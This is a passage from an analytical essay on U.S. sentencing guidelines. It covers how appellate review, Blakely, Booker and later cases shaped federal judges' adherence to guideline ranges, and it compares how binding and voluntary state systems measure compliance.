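Fischman and Schanzenbach found that Democratic appointees were more lenient than Republican appointees, and that the difference grew significantly when review was deferential. They concluded that the prospect of reversal meaningfully constrains district judges.

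A second comparison had a different result. Judges appointed before the guidelines existed departed more often and gave shorter sentences than those appointed later, but the standard of review did not significantly change that gap. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review restrains judges more or less depending on how much they respect the underlying legal regime. That would fit the history, since the older group included the judges who had declared the guidelines unconstitutional. This conclusion is more speculative than the first. The gap would also stay the same if deferential review had loosened the constraint on both groups equally, and the standard of review may have changed the gap without the change reaching statistical significance.

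The method is valid only if nothing else widened the gap between the two parties' appointees in the same years. The PROTECT Act complicates this because political pressure on judges accompanied the stricter standard of review, and it may not have affected both groups equally. Still, the study is better evidence that appellate review constrained judges than the national departure rates around *Koon*, which are compatible with almost any view of such review.

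### How real the threat was

Prosecutors seldom used their right to appeal downward departures. In fiscal 2001 they appealed 25 and won 19. That was about one appeal for every 240 of the nearly 6,000 downward departures that the government had not initiated that year, though some of the appeals concerned sentences from earlier years. Appeals were already rare before *Koon*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted only 33 to 43 a year from 1993 to 1996.

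The threat of reversal may have been effective even though there were so few appeals. Bibas, Schanzenbach and Tiller (2009) argue that it constrains judges before they impose a sentence. If judges avoid departures they expect to be reversed, prosecutors will have few worth appealing, so a small number of appeals is consistent with either a strong or a weak deterrent. The prosecutors' high success rate doesn't settle the question, because they presumably chose the cases they were most likely to win.

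A simpler reason for the small number of appeals is that the government had requested many of these departures or did not object to them, and defendants do not appeal sentences for being too short. The binding rule therefore restrained judges much more when the prosecution opposed a departure than when it agreed, so the within-range rate could fall to 63.9 percent while the judges' own departures stayed near one case in nine.

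The record suggests that people follow a recommendation they dislike when someone may overturn their decision, and use more of their own judgment when reversal becomes less likely. This restraint was partial and depended on whether prosecutors chose to enforce it. Because it worked through the threat of reversal, high adherence in these years is weak evidence of whether judges thought the recommended sentences were right.

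### *Blakely* and the last months

In June 2004 the Supreme Court's decision in *Blakely v. Washington* cast doubt on the binding federal guidelines. Ralph Blakely had pleaded guilty in Washington State to kidnapping his estranged wife, and the facts he admitted allowed a sentence of up to 53 months under the state's guidelines. The judge found that he had acted with deliberate cruelty and sentenced him to 90 months. The Court held that this violated his right to a jury trial. Under the ruling, a judge may exceed the maximum authorized by the verdict or plea only on the basis of a prior conviction, facts a jury has found beyond a reasonable doubt, or facts the defendant has admitted.

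The Court said it expressed no opinion on the federal guidelines, but they worked much the same way. If our bank robber had pleaded guilty without admitting to the gun, a federal judge could have found by a preponderance of the evidence that he brandished it, and the bottom of his range would have risen from 33 months to 57.

After *Blakely*, some federal courts applied the guidelines as before, and others stopped applying them in the usual way. The Commission's table *Guideline Departure Rate by Circuit and District* covers the end of this period, from October 1, 2004 to January 11, 2005. Of 17,504 sentences, 70.9 percent were within the range, 28.4 percent below it and 0.7 percent above it. The within-range rate was only about one percentage point lower than before *Blakely*.

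A district's rate of downward departures can be high because of prosecutors' motions rather than judges' own decisions. In the Eastern District of Kentucky, which had the country's lowest rate of "other" downward departures in 2001, 48.1 percent of the 131 sentences in these months were below the range. The table counts all downward departures together, so if the district's judges still made "other" departures as rarely as before, nearly all of those sentences followed substantial-assistance motions.

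Although the guidelines' authority was in question, judges' continued adherence to the range is weak evidence of how they would treat advisory guidelines. Many courts postponed sentencings until the law was clearer, so the cases that went ahead may not have been typical. A judge who declined to count facts that no jury had found would also have calculated a lower range, and a sentence inside that lower range would have been recorded as within-range. Most judges also had no assurance that a court of appeals would uphold their sentences if they ignored the guidelines. This remained unsettled until January 12, 2005, when *Booker* made the range advisory.

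## Federal departures since the range became advisory in 2005

A jury in Wisconsin convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it. That verdict and his criminal history gave a guideline range of 210 to 262 months. The judge then found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge imposed 360 months. The U.S. Supreme Court decided Booker's case together with that of Ducan Fanfan, whose judge thought *Blakely* forbade such increases and based the sentence on the guilty verdict alone.

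The U.S. Supreme Court split five to four twice. One majority held that the *Blakely* rule applied to the federal guidelines as long as the range was binding. A second majority, which shared only Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg with the first, chose the remedy. It struck two provisions from the Sentencing Reform Act, one that made the range mandatory and one that governed appeals, rather than require juries to find the facts that add points. This made the guidelines, in the Court's words, "effectively advisory".

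Judges could continue to find facts under this remedy, because a fact that changes only an advisory range does not raise the legal maximum. A judge may still find that our bank robber brandished his pistol, and his range is still 57 to 71 months. *Booker* made the range advisory but hardly changed how courts calculate it, so the years before and after the decision are worth comparing. The comparison is imperfect because the standard of appellate review changed on the same day, from *de novo* review of departures to review for reasonableness.

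### The duties that survived

A federal judge still has to calculate the range correctly, consider it together with the other factors in § 3553(a), and explain the sentence. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2012 report to Congress, *Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker on Federal Sentencing*, a court of appeals can find procedural error if the judge fails in any of these duties, treats the guidelines as mandatory, or relies on clearly erroneous facts.

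Judges can protect a sentence against a scoring mistake by acknowledging the possible error and announcing that they would impose the same sentence anyway. In several circuits the sentence then usually survives an appeal, even if the range was wrong. Taken at face value, such a statement means that the disputed points did not influence the sentence. But it also spares the judge a second sentencing hearing, so it is poor evidence of how the judge reached the sentence.

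Judges must explain sentences inside the range too. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., once reversed a within-range sentence partly because the judge had not said why 188 months was necessary. Many other circuits do not require a judge to answer every argument for a lower sentence, so in most courts a judge who stays inside the range has less to explain than one who goes outside it.

### What it costs to leave the range

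*Booker* required courts of appeals to review sentences for reasonableness but did little to define that standard. Three later decisions settled how much risk and trouble a judge takes on by leaving the range.

In June 2007, the Supreme Court held in *Rita v. United States* that a court of appeals may presume a within-range sentence reasonable. Appeals courts need not adopt this presumption, and trial judges may not presume that the range is right. In circuits that adopted the presumption, a judge who calculated the range correctly and stayed inside it faced little risk of reversal. *Rita* lowered that risk without changing the risk for judges who departed.

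*Gall v. United States*, decided in December 2007, made it easier for judges to sentence outside the guidelines range. Brian Gall had joined an ecstasy ring as a college student, quit after several months, and led a law-abiding life for years before his indictment. His range was 30 to 37 months, and the judge gave him probation. The court of appeals reversed because it held that so large a variance required extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the same deferential standard applies to every sentence, "whether inside, just outside, or significantly outside the Guidelines range". It said that a court of appeals may not presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable, or use a formula that demands more justification for each extra percentage point of variance.

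The judge who wants to give our robber 48 months therefore doesn't have to find that the case is unusual. A court of appeals that would have chosen 57 months can't reverse for that reason alone. The judge does have to consider how far the sentence is from the range and give reasons strong enough to support the difference. On the same day, *Kimbrough v. United States* allowed judges to vary from the range because they disagreed with the policy behind the crack cocaine guideline.

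A judge planning a departure had to warn the parties if the ground for it had not been raised by them or in the presentence report. In *Irizarry v. United States*, in June 2008, the Supreme Court held, five to four, that this rule did not cover variances. Richard Irizarry, who had threatened his former wife, had a range of 41 to 51 months and received 60 without such a warning. The ruling probably had little effect on the number of sentences below the range, since defense lawyers have usually asked for them already, but it gave judges another reason to call a sentence outside the range a variance rather than a departure.

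Courts of appeals have applied these rules unevenly. In one case that the U.S. Sentencing Commission describes, the First Circuit upheld probation for defendants who had supplied substandard concrete for Boston's Central Artery tunnel and hidden it with false records, although their range was 87 to 108 months. The Eleventh Circuit rejected probation as "shockingly short" in a securities fraud case with a range of 108 to 135 months. Such reversals are uncommon, partly because the government seldom appeals. In 2012 the Commission asked Congress to make the *Rita* presumption compulsory and to require stronger reasons for sentences far outside the range.

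### The within-range rate since *Booker*

The share of sentences inside the range fell immediately but moderately after the 2005 decision that made the range advisory, from 70.9 percent in the last months before the decision to about 61 percent over the next three years. This drop of about ten points was smaller than the one between 1991 and 1996, when the guidelines were still binding.

| Period | Within range |
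|---|---|
| October 2004 to January 11, 2005 | 70.9% |
| January 12, 2005 to December 2007 | about 61% |
| December 2007 to September 2008 | about 59% |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 53.9% |
| Fiscal 2015 | 47.3% |
| Fiscal 2017 | 49.1% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 51.4% |
| Fiscal 2021 | 42.8% |
| Fiscal 2022 | 41.9% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 45.7% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 51.5% |
| First half of fiscal 2026 | 59.1% |

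The 53.9 percent figure comes from the Commission's 2012 report, which used a somewhat different set of cases than the Commission's annual statistics do, so it is only roughly comparable with the figures in neighboring rows. The last row includes the reclassified early disposition cases. Without them, the figure would be 54.1 percent.

The rate also fell gradually after *Gall*, by about two percentage points in the first ten months, and it kept falling for years afterward.

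The rate has risen, fallen and risen again since 2015, and the categories behind it have not moved together. The figures below combine the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range Over Time* with the preceding year's edition, which goes back to 2015. "Other departures" is 100 minus the sum of the first three columns.

| Fiscal year | Within range | Substantial assistance | Variances | Other departures |
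|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47.3% | 12.4% | 25.0% | 15.3% |
| 2019 | 51.4% | 9.6% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| 2022 | 41.9% | 10.4% | 32.2% | 15.5% |
| 2025 | 51.5% | 8.2% | 31.2% | 9.1% |

Between 2015 and 2019 the within-range rate rose by about four percentage points. The share of variances was the same in both years, so judges were using the freedom that *Booker* gave them as often as before. About two-thirds of the increase in the within-range rate came from a decline in substantial-assistance departures, which require a prosecutor's motion.

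The within-range rate was almost the same in 2019 and 2025, but the variance rate was six percentage points higher in 2025 and the rate of other departures was five points lower. Some of this is probably relabeling of departures as variances, but early disposition departures also became rarer. The sum of the last two columns, which relabeling doesn't affect, was 40.3 percent in both 2015 and 2025 but reached 47.7 percent in 2022.

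Two of the 94 federal districts also raise the newest national figure. In the first half of fiscal 2026, the Southern and Western Districts of Texas handled 28.6 percent of the cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's comparison, and about four-fifths of their sentences fell inside the range. Without these districts, the national within-range rate would have been 50.9 percent instead of 59.1 percent.

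### The gap between the minimum and the sentence

The Commission's second long-running series compares the average guideline minimum with the average sentence. If the average minimum is 60 months and the average sentence is 51, the gap is nine months, or 15 percent. Unlike the within-range rate, this measure reflects the size of departures.

The gap between the average sentence and the average guideline minimum is a net figure, so sentences above the minimum offset sentences below it. If two robbers each have a minimum of 57 months and receive 48 and 66, their average sentence is 57 and the gap is zero, although one was sentenced nine months below the range. Cases with long recommended sentences also affect the gap more than cases with short ones, so a large increase in minor immigration cases changes the gap less than it changes the within-range rate.

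| Fiscal year | Legal regime | Average sentence below average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Binding | 16.1% |
| 2001 | Binding, after *Koon* | 17.2% |
| 2004 | Binding, after the PROTECT Act | 10.2% |
| 2005 | Mostly advisory | 13.1% |
| 2007 | Advisory | 14.1% |
| 2009 | Advisory, after *Gall* | 16.7% |
| 2011 | Advisory | 17.9% |
| 2012 | Advisory | 19.0% |
| 2014 | Advisory | 24.3% |
| 2017 | Advisory | 21.9% |

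The figures through 2011 come from the 2012 report. The later figures come from its update, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Influence of the Guidelines on Federal Sentencing* (2020). The two series do not match exactly. For 2008, the gap is 14.8 percent in the first and 13.4 percent in the second.

By this measure, adherence to the guidelines after six years of the advisory system was roughly what it had been in 2001, when the range was binding. Much of the fall in adherence after 2004 reversed the rise that had come with the PROTECT Act. The fall therefore looks steep in a series that starts in 2004 but hardly appears until 2012 in one that starts in 2001.

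The similarity between 2001 and 2011 is a little misleading. Substantial-assistance departures, which produce the deepest cuts, had become less common by 2011. Other below-range sentences must have made up the difference, including those judges imposed on their own initiative.

The wider gap between sentences and guideline minimums after 2011 is harder to explain away. The average sentence was 8.7 months below the average guideline minimum from *Booker* to *Gall*, 9.9 months below it from *Gall* to September 2011, and 13.2 months below it in fiscal 2012 through 2017. The gap peaked in 2014 and then narrowed slightly, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission interprets as a sign that the guidelines' influence had stabilized.

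The Commission repeated the analysis on cases where it thought judges had a meaningful choice. It excluded cases in which a mandatory minimum overrode the range and those with substantial-assistance or early disposition departures. It also excluded cases that would distort the percentages, such as those with a guideline minimum of life or of less than ten months. That left 460,681 of 862,193 cases. In 2017 the gap in this group was 16.5 percent, compared with 21.9 percent overall. Most of the difference came from removing the substantial-assistance cases, in which the average reduction was 51.8 percent.

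### Why the gap is not a measure of influence

The Commission calls the gap a measure of the guidelines' influence. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court relied on the Commission's data for the claim that "when a Guidelines range moves up or down, offenders' sentences move with it". The Court barred judges from sentencing under a newer Manual that gave a higher range than the one in force at the time of the crime.

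Average sentences and average minimums move together, but they could do so for several reasons. If prosecutors bring more serious drug cases one year, the average minimum rises because the scores are higher, and the average sentence would rise even if judges ignored the scores. In its 2012 report, the Commission attributes the parallel movement to the seriousness of offenses, defendants' criminal records and changes to the guidelines, but only the changes to the guidelines can reveal whether the guidelines influence judges.

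A widening gap between sentences and guideline minimums is also ambiguous, because it can occur even when judges give the guidelines as much weight as before. In the model introduced earlier, the sentence is a weighted average of the judge's own view and the recommendation. Suppose a judge in a fraud case thinks 20 months is right and weights that view and the guideline minimum equally. If the minimum is 24 months, the judge imposes 22, which is 8 percent below the minimum. If the minimum rises to 40, the same judge imposes 30, which is 25 percent below it. The percentage gap has tripled with no change in the weights, and the higher minimum has added eight months to the sentence.

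Something similar seems to have happened with economic crimes. Between *Booker* and *Gall*, their average sentence was 1.7 months below the average guideline minimum. From 2012 through 2017, it was 8.2 months below. Guideline minimums for these crimes were generally rising, and average sentences rose too, but by less. We wouldn't expect this pattern if judges had simply begun ignoring the guidelines, though it doesn't prove that the guidelines still influenced them, since the crimes may have become more serious.

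In 2014 the Commission lowered the offense levels for most drug quantities by two, and in 2016 it rewrote the guideline for illegal reentry. The gaps for both crimes then narrowed, and the Commission concluded that the amendments appeared to have strengthened the guidelines' influence. But moving a recommendation closer to what judges already want narrows the gap even if judges give the recommendation no more weight than before. So part of the steadiness after 2014 probably came from the Commission moving the guidelines toward judges' preferences, rather than from judges becoming more deferential.

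### Fading authority or a lasting hold?

The share of sentences that look like judges' own overrides is the most useful series for studying deference. In the Commission's 2012 report, 53.9 percent of sentences from *Gall* to September 2011 were within the range and 26.8 percent were below it with the government's support. The remaining 19.3 percent look like judges' own overrides. The figures below for earlier and later periods are the ones already given.

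| Period | Judges' own overrides |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001 | 11.5% |
| May 2003 to June 24, 2004 | 6.3% |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 19.3% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 25.1% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 23.4% |
| First half of fiscal 2026 | 22.3–24.7% |

Judges now depart from the recommended range on their own initiative about twice as often as in 2001 and nearly four times as often as under the PROTECT Act. Definitions changed somewhat over these 25 years, but not enough to explain the increase.

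*Booker* and *Gall* mainly affected how often judges left the range, while the size of their reductions hardly changed. When judges went below the range without the government's support, the average cut was close to 40 percent of the guideline minimum, or 17 to 21 months, in every period from *Koon* through 2011. This is surprising because judges needed an unusual case to depart under the binding rule, and one might expect the ordinary cases that became eligible after 2005 to attract smaller cuts.

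The timing fits a gradual loss of authority better than a purely legal effect. Departing became legally easier in 2005 and again in 2007 and 2008. The gap kept widening until 2014, six years after *Irizarry*, with no comparable change in the law during those years. If judges had responded only to the legal changes, the measures should have settled within a year or two. Judges may have needed time to lose the habit of conforming, and new judges who had never sentenced under the binding rule joined the bench. Rising ranges for fraud would also have widened the gap slowly.

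But the within-range rate was four points higher in 2025 than in 2015. If the guidelines had steadily lost authority, the rate should have been well below its 2015 level by now.

**Caseload.** A changing mix of crimes can't explain the long rise in overrides. Immigration cases made up 29.0 percent of the caseload from *Gall* to 2011 and 29.8 percent in fiscal 2024, yet the within-range rate was about eight percentage points lower in 2024 and the override rate was about six points higher. The mix explains much more of the recent recovery in the within-range rate, as the earlier calculation without immigration cases showed. In the first half of fiscal 2026, 82.5 percent of immigration sentences were within the range, compared with 43.0 percent of all others. The rate for other cases was up from 40.3 percent in 2025, partly because of the reclassified early disposition cases, a few of which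 involve drugs.

The national rate of within-range sentences has tended to move with Justice Department instructions to prosecutors. Soon after *Booker*, the department told prosecutors to seek sentences within the range in all but extraordinary cases. By 2012 it had ordered every district to set up an early disposition program for illegal reentry, which pushed more sentences below the range. In May 2017 it told prosecutors to charge the most serious offense they could readily prove, and the within-range rate rose from 49.1 to 51.0 percent in the next fiscal year. The department withdrew that policy in January 2021, and the rate fell from 50.4 to 42.8 percent that fiscal year. The department restored the policy in February 2025, and the rate rose from 45.7 to 51.5 percent that fiscal year.

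The match is suggestive, but each change came soon after a new administration took office, and new administrations also change how many immigration cases they bring. The pandemic also disrupted courts and prisons in 2020 and 2021. A charging policy mostly affects the range itself, so it could raise or lower the within-range rate. If prosecutors bring harsher charges, the recommended sentence goes up, and a judge who dislikes the result has more reason to vary. The share of variances jumped from 26.3 to 31.0 percent in 2021, just when the department relaxed its policy, but the published figures do not show how much of that jump came from prosecutors agreeing to lower sentences and how much from judges acting alone.

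The guidelines nevertheless appear to have kept their influence in most cases. Twenty years after judges gained the right to disregard the range, roughly three-quarters of sentences are either inside it or below it with the prosecution's support. The average sentence barely changed when the guidelines became advisory, going from 53 months under the PROTECT Act to 54 months between *Booker* and *Gall*. The later fall to 49 months was partly due to the growing number of immigration cases, which carry short sentences.

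I think the change in law mattered most, roughly doubling or tripling the rate of overrides from its 2004 low. I would put habit and rising ranges second, which spread the change over a decade, and prosecutors and caseload third, which account for most of the swings since 2015.

### *Beaird*: who controls the score

Judges must calculate even an advisory range correctly, so disputes over the scoring rules still reach the Supreme Court. Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon. The guideline sets a higher offense level when the gun can take a "large capacity magazine" but does not define the term. The Commission's commentary, the explanatory notes printed with each guideline, defines it as a magazine that holds more than 15 rounds, and Beaird's held 17. Counting it raised his range from 51–63 months to 63–78. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases,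 the judge imposed 72 months and the court of appeals affirmed.

The 72-month sentence is inside the higher range and nine months above the top of the lower one. The Commission would record it as agreement or as an upward override, depending on how much authority an explanatory note has.

Under *Stinson v. United States* (1993), judges must follow the commentary unless it violates the Constitution or a statute, or plainly misreads the guideline it explains. Courthouse News' *Justices to reconsider power of federal sentencing advice* reported that the Court had agreed to decide whether this is still the right rule. Since *Stinson*, the Court has told judges to defer much less to federal agencies' interpretations of the law. The Department of Justice no longer defends the judgment against Beaird and, in its *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur* (2026), asks the Court to set it aside,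 so the justices appointed a private lawyer, Anthony Dick, to defend the existing rule.

At the argument on October 13, 2026, the Court appeared skeptical of ending deference (Bantz, 2026, *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*). Some justices worried that thousands of prisoners would ask courts to reconsider their sentences. Justice Neil Gorsuch worried instead that a ruling for deference could undermine the Court's recent decisions against it (Buehler, 2026, *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*). The Court does not appear to have ruled by November 20, 2026, when *MVP* (LaRowe, 2026) mentioned Dick's appointment without reporting an outcome.

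If the Court rejects *Stinson*, some defendants' ranges will fall even though their crimes have not changed. Judges who resentence them will have to decide whether the old sentence still seems right without the score that supported it.

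## Binding and voluntary grids in the states

In the latest official figures, judges in Minnesota, where the guidelines are binding, followed them in 71.5 percent of felony cases in 2024. In Virginia and Maryland, where the guidelines are voluntary and judges may ignore them, the rates for fiscal 2025 were higher, at 81.4 and 83.2 percent. If judges follow a range because the law makes them, states with binding guidelines should have fewer departures than states with voluntary ones. But much of the difference between these rates comes from what each commission counts and how wide it makes its ranges.

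### What the law asks of judges

*The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* (Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt, 2019) lists five states with presumptive guidelines: Kansas, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Washington. Eight states and the District of Columbia have voluntary guidelines, Alabama has both kinds, and most states have none. States with the same label can still differ considerably in how they treat a judge who sentences outside the range.

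| State | Legal force | Reasons for a departure | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Presumptive | Substantial and compelling, on the record | Either side may appeal |
| Washington | Presumptive | Substantial and compelling, in writing | Either side may appeal |
| Pennsylvania | Advisory, but courts must consider it | Required | An appeals court may set aside an unreasonable departure |
| Maryland | Advisory, but courts must consider it | Required on the worksheet | A departure is not in itself a ground for appeal |
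| Virginia | Advisory, but courts must review it | Required in writing | Failure to follow the guidelines is not reviewable |

In May 1980, Minnesota became the first state to use sentencing guidelines. They cover all felonies except those with life sentences, and each box on the grid recommends either prison or probation, and a number of months. According to the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *2024 Sentencing Practices Report* (2026), a judge may go up to 15 percent below or 20 percent above that number without departing from the guidelines. For a recommended 24 months, the range is 21 to 28 months.

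Washington also uses a grid for felonies, and its ranges can be very narrow. Ralph Blakely's was 49 to 53 months.

Pennsylvania's guidelines, which extend to misdemeanors, are hard to classify as binding or voluntary. They are advisory, but an appeals court can overturn an unreasonable departure, as in the federal system after *Booker*. The Pennsylvania Code also requires courts to consider guidelines for fines.

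Pennsylvania also has a standard range with a mitigated range below it and an aggravated range above. In one drug case sentenced in June 2024, the standard range for a lesser charge was 15 to 20 months, with the mitigated range extending nine months below it and the aggravated range nine months above. A ten-month sentence would be outside the standard range but inside the mitigated one, so the rate of conformity depends on which ranges count as conforming. Comparisons over time are also difficult because the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Research and Data* page separates cases under the 2024 edition of the guidelines from those under earlier editions.

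Virginia's guidelines cover about 95 percent of felony sentencings. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in a worksheet, and the judge must confirm in court having reviewed it. Maryland's guidelines cover most cases in its circuit courts, the main trial courts for serious crimes. They have separate grids for offenses against persons, drug offenses and property offenses.

### What the official rates count

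| State | Latest rate | Earlier rate | What counts as following the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 71.5% (2024) | 87% (1981), 73% (2002) | The recommended choice between prison and probation, and a length within the range |
| Maryland | 83.2% (fiscal 2025) | 77.9% (fiscal 2016) | A sentence within the range, any binding plea, and some treatment and time-served sentences |
| Virginia | 81.4% (fiscal 2025) | Over 75% (all cases since 1995) | The recommended type of sanction and length, with allowances for rounding, time served and remorse |

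Maryland's rule on binding pleas has the largest effect. In these agreements the parties settle on a specific sentence and the judge approves it. Since 2001 the state has counted every such sentence as compliant, even when it falls far outside the guidelines range, on the theory that it reflects the local view of an appropriate punishment. Binding pleas made up 30.3 percent of cases in fiscal 2025, according to the Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

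Without the binding pleas, compliant sentences are 52.9 percent of the original total, or 75.9 percent of the remaining cases. The share of all sentences that actually fell inside the range could therefore be from about 53 to 83 percent, depending on how many binding pleas fell inside it.

The minimum could be lower than 53 percent, because Maryland also counts some other sentences outside the range as compliant. Some sentences to drug court, home detention or treatment count if the suspended part of the sentence would bring the total up to the range. A sentence to time already served counts even when that time exceeds the top of the range. Sentences with drug court, home detention or similar options made up 7.1 percent of cases. If all of them were outside the range and none were binding pleas, the minimum would fall to about 46 percent, before adjusting for sentences to time served.

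Researchers who examined a sample of Maryland sentences found fewer than half inside the range. That finding and the official rate can both be right, because the official rate includes departures that the commission has decided to accept.

Cases without an agreement between the parties better show what Maryland judges do on their own. In fiscal 2025, 79.8 percent of single-charge defendants who pleaded guilty without an agreement received a compliant sentence. After jury trials, the figure was 76.6 percent. These rates are high, so the binding-plea rule doesn't explain most of Maryland's apparent adherence, although the allowances for treatment and time served still apply.

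Virginia treats plea agreements more strictly, counting a sentence outside the range as a departure even if both sides agreed to it. Judges cite plea agreements more often than any other reason for departures both above and below the range. Virginia also excludes cases in which the court deferred its finding, which removed 4,267 of the 23,097 worksheets it received in fiscal 2025.

But a change in July 2021 made it much easier for a low sentence to count as following the guidelines. If the judge finds that the defendant accepted responsibility, expressed remorse or gave substantial assistance, the bottom of the range drops to zero if it was three years or less, and by half if it was higher. For example, if the range is two to five years and the judge finds that the defendant expressed remorse, any sentence from no time to five years now counts as following the guidelines.

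The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) says that judges used this provision in 17.8 percent of cases, and that just over half of those cases would otherwise have counted as departures. Without it, Virginia's agreement rate would have been about nine percentage points lower, at roughly 72 percent, almost the same as Minnesota's.

The official rate has stayed around 80 percent for more than a decade, so by this calculation judges may now go below the original range more often than they did before 2021. They may also have responded to the rule itself, because a judge who would once have stopped at the bottom of the range can now go lower without explaining a departure.

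Virginia has a smaller allowance, counting a sentence as agreeing with the guidelines if it is within 5 percent of the recommended range. A two-year sentence therefore agrees with a range that ends at one year and 11 months. The state's published case data have two concurrence fields, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* page describes a different method of calculating each.

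The District of Columbia's compliance rate depends on how compliance is defined. The D.C. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report Overview* gives a rate of 97.9 percent for felonies, but only 93.5 percent received the recommended type of sentence within the recommended range. The other 4.4 percent did not, but the commission still counted them as compliant. Even the lower figure is far above Minnesota's, although D.C.'s guidelines are voluntary.

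### Minnesota's overall rate hides a large disagreement

Minnesota's single departure rate combines two kinds of cases that judges treat very differently. In 2024, the guidelines recommended probation in 8,786 of 14,193 cases, and judges sent only 33 of those defendants to prison. The guidelines recommended prison in the other 5,407 cases, and judges chose probation in 2,211 of them, or 41 percent, up from 19 percent in 1981.

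Minnesota judges impose prison in about 59 percent of the cases where the state's binding guidelines call for it. Virginia judges impose more than six months of incarceration in 75.9 percent of the cases where the state's voluntary guidelines recommend it. The thresholds differ, since a Minnesota prison sentence is longer than a year, and the states send different crimes to their felony courts. But neither the width of the ranges nor Virginia's allowance for remorse affects this comparison. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal force alone produces adherence.

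Prosecutors' positions account for much of Minnesota's result, as they do in the federal record. Courts reported that the prosecutor recommended, agreed to or did not oppose 64 percent of the departures from prison to probation. The prosecutor objected to 14 percent, and the prosecutor's position on the rest is unknown. Judges therefore overrode both the guidelines and the prosecutor in between 6 and 15 percent of cases where the guidelines recommended prison.

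The state requires a strong reason for each departure, but the reasons judges give most often are that the defendant is suited to probation or treatment, which could apply to many defendants. Only 1 to 2 percent of all cases lead to an appeal of the sentence, and appeals were also rare under the binding federal rule.

Minnesota's departure rates are not fully comparable over time because the commission changed what it counts. Until 2015 it counted a defendant's request for prison instead of probation as an upward departure, and these requests made up 85 percent of upward departures. In 2024 there were 234 such requests, about 1.6 percent of all cases. The latest departure rate would probably have been slightly higher under the old rule, so the change cannot explain the rate's rise since 1981.

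### Wide ranges and familiar numbers

A judge who ignores the guidelines is more likely to impose a sentence that falls within a wide range than within a narrow one. Under the federal rule, a range that starts at four years can end no higher than five. In Maryland's grid for offenses against persons, ranges that start at four years end at eight, nine or ten. A seven-year sentence would fall within all of these Maryland ranges but exceed the top of the federal range by at least two years.

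Some of Maryland's drug ranges are even wider in relative terms. Two-thirds of the state's drug offenses in fiscal 2025 belonged to a category that includes dealing cocaine. For a defendant in that category with a middling criminal record, the range is six months to five years, so two judges could both comply while giving sentences that differ by a factor of ten.

Virginia's commission also describes its ranges as relatively broad, and says it made them so to leave judges discretion. In fiscal 2025, among sentences that fell within the range when the recommendation exceeded six months, 76 percent were below the midpoint and 17 percent were above it. The two shares should be about equal if judges' own preferences were spread evenly around the midpoint. The pattern suggests that many judges think the middle of the range is too high, and that they would depart more often if the ranges were narrower.

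Both states also based their recommendations largely on past sentences. Maryland's commission describes its guidelines as mainly descriptive: they show a judge how colleagues sentence a typical case. The commission aims for at least 65 percent compliance and considers changing the guidelines when judges depart too often. If such changes keep the guidelines in line with the sentences judges impose, the compliance rate will stay high even if no judge follows the recommendations.

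Virginia provides a partial test because its recommendations follow past practice more closely for some defendants than for others. For people with no current or earlier violent conviction, the guidelines reflect the time similar offenders served before the state abolished parole in 1995. For people with violent convictions, state law raises the recommendation, in some cases to six times what similar offenders used to serve. In fiscal 2025, judges agreed with 83 percent of the ordinary recommendations and 77 percent of the raised ones. When they departed from the raised ones, they sentenced below them about 69 percent of the time.

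The direction of the gap fits the idea that judges agree more readily with familiar numbers, but six points is a small gap for such large increases. One explanation is that the guidelines led judges to give longer sentences to violent offenders. Another is that the new numbers were more familiar than they look. Under parole, prisoners often served much less than the sentence a judge had announced, so a recommendation well above the old time served could still resemble the old sentence.

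The guidelines that Virginia judges use for probation violations provide stronger evidence. These were also voluntary and applied by the same courts, but the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *VCSC Newsletter Spring 2022* (2022) reports a concurrence rate of only 55 percent over several years beginning in fiscal 2014. The rate rose in the first half of fiscal 2022, but better recommendations may not be the only reason, because a state law limiting punishment for technical violations, such as missing an appointment, took effect at the start of that year. The earlier gap of about 25 points between the two sets of guidelines still shows that Virginia judges do not simply follow whatever the worksheet recommends, and the content of a voluntary recommendation appears to matter a great deal.

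Virginia's judges may also have reasons to stay within the guidelines range, even though a defendant cannot appeal on the ground that a judge ignored the guidelines. The legislature elects circuit judges for eight-year terms and decides whether to reelect them, so a judge who expects legislators to examine his record might avoid unusual sentences. The concurrence rate does not distinguish this caution from agreement with the guidelines. Minnesota's judges must also win election, though by popular vote, so job security does not neatly separate binding systems from voluntary ones.

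Revising guidelines to match practice is controversial in states where the guidelines are supposed to be binding. Minnesota's commission began a comprehensive review in 2025, and some commissioners had indicated they wanted to bring the guidelines closer to what judges do. The policy group American Experiment called this "backwards" in *Report to the Minnesota Legislature reveals a troubling lack of judicial adherence*, and wants the state to change the departure process so that judges adhere more consistently. Either reform could raise the official adherence rate, but only the second would do so by changing sentences.

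### How states responded to *Blakely*

*Blakely* threatened binding guidelines beyond Washington State. In a 2006 article defending voluntary guidelines as an effective way to keep sentencing structured, John Pfaff counted twelve other states whose systems probably violated the new rule. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in her dissent, "Over 20 years of sentencing reform are all but lost."

That did not happen, partly because judges could still find facts that justified a lower sentence, and voluntary guidelines were unaffected. Edwards and colleagues write that the decision effectively invalidated presumptive guidelines in Pfaff's thirteen states, but they also list four of those states among the places that still had such guidelines more than a decade later.

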